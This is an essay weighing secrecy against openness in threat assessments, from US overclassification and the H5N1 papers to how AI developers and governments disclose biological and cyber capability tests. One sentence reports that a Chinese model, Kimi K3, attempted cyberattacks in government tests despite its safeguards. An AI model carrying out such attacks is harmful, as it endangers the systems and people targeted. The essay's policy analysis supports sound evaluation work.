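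It is often hard to say whether officials have overclassified a document. Inspectors who reviewed classification at US agencies had no generally accepted definition of overclassification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. Classifying a document also requires a judgement about future harm, on which honest officials can disagree.

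### Why officials classify too much

Under US rules, officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to, but their incentives favor secrecy. Suppose publishing a report would bring the country 10 units of benefit, with a 1 percent chance of causing 200 units of harm. The expected harm is 2, so the country gains 8 on average. But the official who approves publication gets almost none of the benefit, and could lose a security clearance or a job if the harm occurs. Nobody is likely to punish the official for needless secrecy.

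The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that officials risked penalties for sharing information and got few rewards for it, but faced no consequences for the long-term harm caused by overclassifying it. In early 2000 the CIA knew that one future 9/11 hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't put either on a watchlist until August 2001. Needless classification was only part of the reason, since officials also misunderstood the legal rules on sharing and failed to follow up on what they knew.

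The commission also thought that publicity might have disrupted the plot. That August, the FBI had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member taking flying lessons. One of the plotters later told interrogators that the man in charge would have cancelled the attacks if he had known about the arrest. A prisoner's statement about what someone else would have done is weak evidence, but it suggests that what attackers learn about their enemies can also deter them.

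In 2010, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which allowed agencies to consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses and required their inspectors general to review classification by September 2013. Courthouse News notes that the act mentioned public access in passing but mostly called for more communication between agencies.

The reviews found few problems. The CIA's inspector general found no overclassification in a sample of finished intelligence reports, a spokesman told the Huffington Post (2014). The Department of Homeland Security's review was also broadly favourable. In 2015 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found training gaps at five of them but no needless secrecy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Clapper told Congress over-classification in 2010 is problem* (2015).

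People who had read a lot of classified material said that too much of it was classified. James Clapper told the Senate in 2010, before he became director of national intelligence, that intelligence agencies tended to overclassify. Two others gave figures based on impressions rather than measurements. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read for it shouldn't have been classified, and in 2004 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the share might be about half.

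Both sides could be right, because the inspectors mostly checked whether officials had followed procedures. An official can follow procedure by copying a "Secret" marking from an older document that never needed it. The 2015 review looked for documents that officials had classified to avoid embarrassment or to delay the release of information unrelated to national security, so it would not have caught officials who were just too cautious.

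A better test of overclassification is to have someone outside the agency review its decisions. A US appeals panel reviews refusals to declassify documents when people challenge them, and it has released at least part of most of the documents it has considered. This suggests that overclassification is a real problem, although people tend to appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents are decades old.

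### The case for secrecy

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Instructions for a weapon are the obvious example, but attackers can also benefit from learning which ideas worry experts. Public warnings that exaggerate a threat can therefore increase it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

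Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a government that withholds a harmless report can still publish it later. So when officials are unsure whether a report is dangerous, a short delay often risks less harm than immediate publication.

One argument for secrecy is that someone can combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author had no access to secrets and had worked out the ideas from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI probably strengthens this argument, because a model can search thousands of papers for pieces that fit together.

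Almost any fact could be the last piece of some puzzle, so an official could use the argument to withhold almost anything. Officials who rely on it should at least have to tell a reviewer with a security clearance which facts they are worried about and what someone could do with those facts.

### The dispute over bird flu research

A hard test of the case for secrecy came in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin tried to publish research on H5N1 bird flu. Their experiments indicated that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though doctors had probably missed some mild cases.

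In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Its members feared that an attacker or a careless laboratory could use those details. Opponents replied that scientists needed them to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and to check the results.

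As a compromise, the full papers could have gone only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping them from passing the papers on. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting one up quickly wasn't practical, and it favoured publishing in full after a delay.

In March the board reviewed revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers came out within three months.

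The board's members had read everything, and they still changed their recommendation in under four months and disagreed about the second paper. This should lower anyone's confidence in judging whether a disclosure is harmful or safe. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such an attack would have been unlikely anyway.

The review also came too late, after the scientists had finished the work, Fouchier had described it at a conference, and the journals had sent the papers to reviewers. AI testers can avoid this by deciding before they run a test what they will publish.

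### What secrecy does to a forecast

Outsiders can't check the assumptions behind a secret forecast, even an accurate one. Even reviewers with clearances can reach the wrong conclusion if they see only part of the work. The committee that reviewed the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment published an interim report with recommendations after two days of meetings with the Department of Homeland Security, before it had received the department's full document. According to the National Research Council, the full document and further meetings significantly changed the committee's overall view and led it to advise against using the assessment.

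The committee couldn't reproduce any of the results, because DHS had rescaled them without giving the number it divided by. The committee asked for documentation complete enough for scientific peer review, including the source of every input. Outsiders can follow the dispute because both sides made their main points in public. The review didn't require anyone to publish sensitive facts about the pathogens.

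Errors also last longer when fewer people look for them. If reviewers work independently and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake, three reviewers have a 49 percent chance of catching it, and 30 have a 99.9 percent chance. Colleagues in one agency often share the same assumptions, so adding more of them helps less.

Secrecy also makes forecasts harder to score, although an agency can score its own internally. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were mostly accurate and the analysts, if anything, underconfident. The study reported this without revealing what the forecasts were about, so other agencies have little excuse for not publishing similar scores.

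### What AI developers have published

AI developers publish much more about their biological tests than DHS did about its assessment, but they often leave out what readers need to check their conclusions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three models from spring 2025 with a checklist of what outside experts need to know. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

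At least one report fully met eight of the 23 items on the checklist and at least partly met eight more. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The three companies were among the most open. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help attackers but disclosed no details of its methods.

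Small omissions can change what a result seems to mean. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. (One comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test.)

In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but readers could not tell how much that choice mattered until the test's creators published results from the harder one.

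No government classified the missing details, so this isn't overclassification. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left some out for security or commercial reasons, or to keep test questions out of future training data. These reasons could justify withholding most questions, but they don't explain why a developer wouldn't say which results would change its mind. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats but didn't explain how its tests led to that conclusion.

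Some later disclosures were more useful. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, before the model's release and with its biological filters off, and published its assessment. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Anthropic's September report on suspected misuse described five biology cases but left out what Claude had written for the users.

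### What governments have published

The United States moved towards secrecy in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The order doesn't mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and developers can then choose to give the government early access to such models.

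A week later, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the pause came amid concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

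During the pause, in July, CAISI and its UK counterpart, AISI, still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, now renamed, had stopped publishing its research by November. It had no permanent leader, which may have contributed.

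The administration has also kept its rules for testing private. It finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued and obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

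Secrecy could soon extend to some AI research results. Linford (2026), in *NSA seeks first look at AI code-breaking as oversight shifts*, reports that Google and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking work at the NSA's request, and that the agency is considering security clearances for this work and a right to see the results first. The proposal concerns new discoveries in cryptography, not tests of how much a model helps attackers.

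Classifying parts of a cyber test makes sense because the tasks may involve unpatched software flaws, and a model could learn the answers if the questions became public. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the rule for deciding which models are covered. Under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes.

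The evidence shows that the US government is publishing less, but not that it has overclassified its AI tests. The government can pause a report without classifying it, and outsiders can't judge how harmful the withheld results would be without seeing them. Research on propaganda is the most likely case of needless secrecy. In an August letter asking the commerce secretary why CAISI couldn't publish, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that it had stopped reporting how Chinese models manipulate content. Those findings seem unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack.

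Some secrecy may also leave people less safe. CAISI had earlier warned the public about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, said in a letter that such research helps businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and asked for publication "to the extent possible".

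AISI has been more open. Its report on the Zero Energy cyber test disclosed the configuration mistake that had given the models extra access, so readers could take it into account. But AISI depends on developers for access to their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. By December, AISI had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had not withheld its models permanently.

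### What to publish and what to withhold

The parts of a test differ greatly in how much they help a forecaster and how much they could help an attacker, but people debating openness often treat the test as a single thing to publish or withhold.

| Item | Value to a forecaster | Help to an attacker | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial design | High | Very low if it leaves out technical steps | Publish |
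| Sample size | High | None | Publish |
| Success rates | High | Low, but may show which model helps most | Publish, after fixing any serious weakness |
| Threshold rules | High | Usually low | Publish |
| Test questions | Moderate | Varies | Publish a safe example and show reviewers the rest |
| Model outputs | Moderate | Sometimes high | Publish the scores and show reviewers the outputs |
| Protocols | Low | High for dangerous work | Withhold |

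The details most useful to a forecaster are mostly not the most dangerous to publish. For instance, readers can use a trial's sample size to judge whether it could have detected a doubling of the success rate, while an attacker can do nothing with that number. Success rates are less clear-cut, because a report that one model helped far more than the others could lead attackers to choose that model.

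Threshold rules also have a drawback, because a developer that knows the exact threshold might tune its model to score just below it. Governments can reduce this problem by publishing the rule but keeping the test questions secret.

Active Site showed that a biology trial can disclose a lot without giving instructions. It published the design, the number of volunteers, the models the volunteers used and the success rates for each task, including results that suggested AI was unhelpful. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the study, and the public summary names the tasks without explaining how to do them.

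This openness helped others improve on the original analysis. SecureBio and RAND could trace many of the plasmid failures to bad designs because they could read the volunteers' transcripts and notebooks as well as the success rates. Readers could also compare the trial's results with forecasts made beforehand, and METR recommends registering such predictions in advance in its essay on the trial.

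Active Site's approach won't suit every study. A trial of experts working on new pathogens could produce dangerous results even if its design looked harmless, so the researchers might have to withhold more than Active Site did.

### Reviewers, tiers and delays

Reviewers with security clearances can check sensitive work without making it public. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's AI standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they might hesitate to embarrass the government agencies that fund them. A rule letting reviewers publish their overall verdict without the agency's approval would help.

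*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach for company tests. Developers would leave dangerous details out of their reports, share those details with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The statement has to be specific for readers to rely on it, such as "we read all 33 questions and agree that they cover the hardest steps" rather than just "we reviewed the tests."

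Tiered access gives different groups different amounts of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes three tiers. The public would get the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies would also get full threat models and detailed methods. Weaknesses in particular models would be shared only with people who need to know, such as the developer.

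This is a reasonable way to divide most of the material, and having such a system ready is better than inventing one during a dispute, as officials tried to do with bird flu. But the forum would usually keep detailed methods for uplift studies out of public reports. Active Site, which the forum helped to fund, published enough about its methods for outsiders to find their limitations. People can also come to be considered trusted because they are friendly, so the list should include critics.

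The forum mentions an argument that developers should disclose more when they say a model can't do something dangerous, and less when a model has crossed a threshold. This makes sense for the dangerous details, but it would distort the public record. If a developer runs ten trials and publishes full results from only the seven that are reassuring, an outsider who averages the published trials will underestimate the risk. Attackers could also take a suddenly vague report as a sign that a model had crossed a threshold. Developers can avoid both problems by publishing the same basic items whatever the result.

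Delayed release works well for weaknesses that somebody can fix. The forum suggests sharing them more widely after a repair or a fixed period, such as 12 months. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a finding has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Publishing it now brings 5 units of benefit if it is harmless and does 30 units of harm if it is dangerous.

| Policy | Expected value |
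|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Wait a year, find out whether it is dangerous, and publish only if it is harmless | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and publish anyway | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 0.6 |

The delay reduces the benefit of a harmless finding from 5 to 4, but it is still the best policy if reviewers use the year to find out whether the finding is dangerous. If they learn nothing, delaying is worse than publishing immediately. The benefit may fall much faster for AI findings, because a year-old result usually describes a model that its developer has replaced.

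An agency can also keep a forecast secret now and prove later that it made it. It would publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the forecast's text, and release the forecast years later. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed. The agency would have to do this for every forecast and commit to releasing them all, because otherwise it could reveal only the accurate ones.
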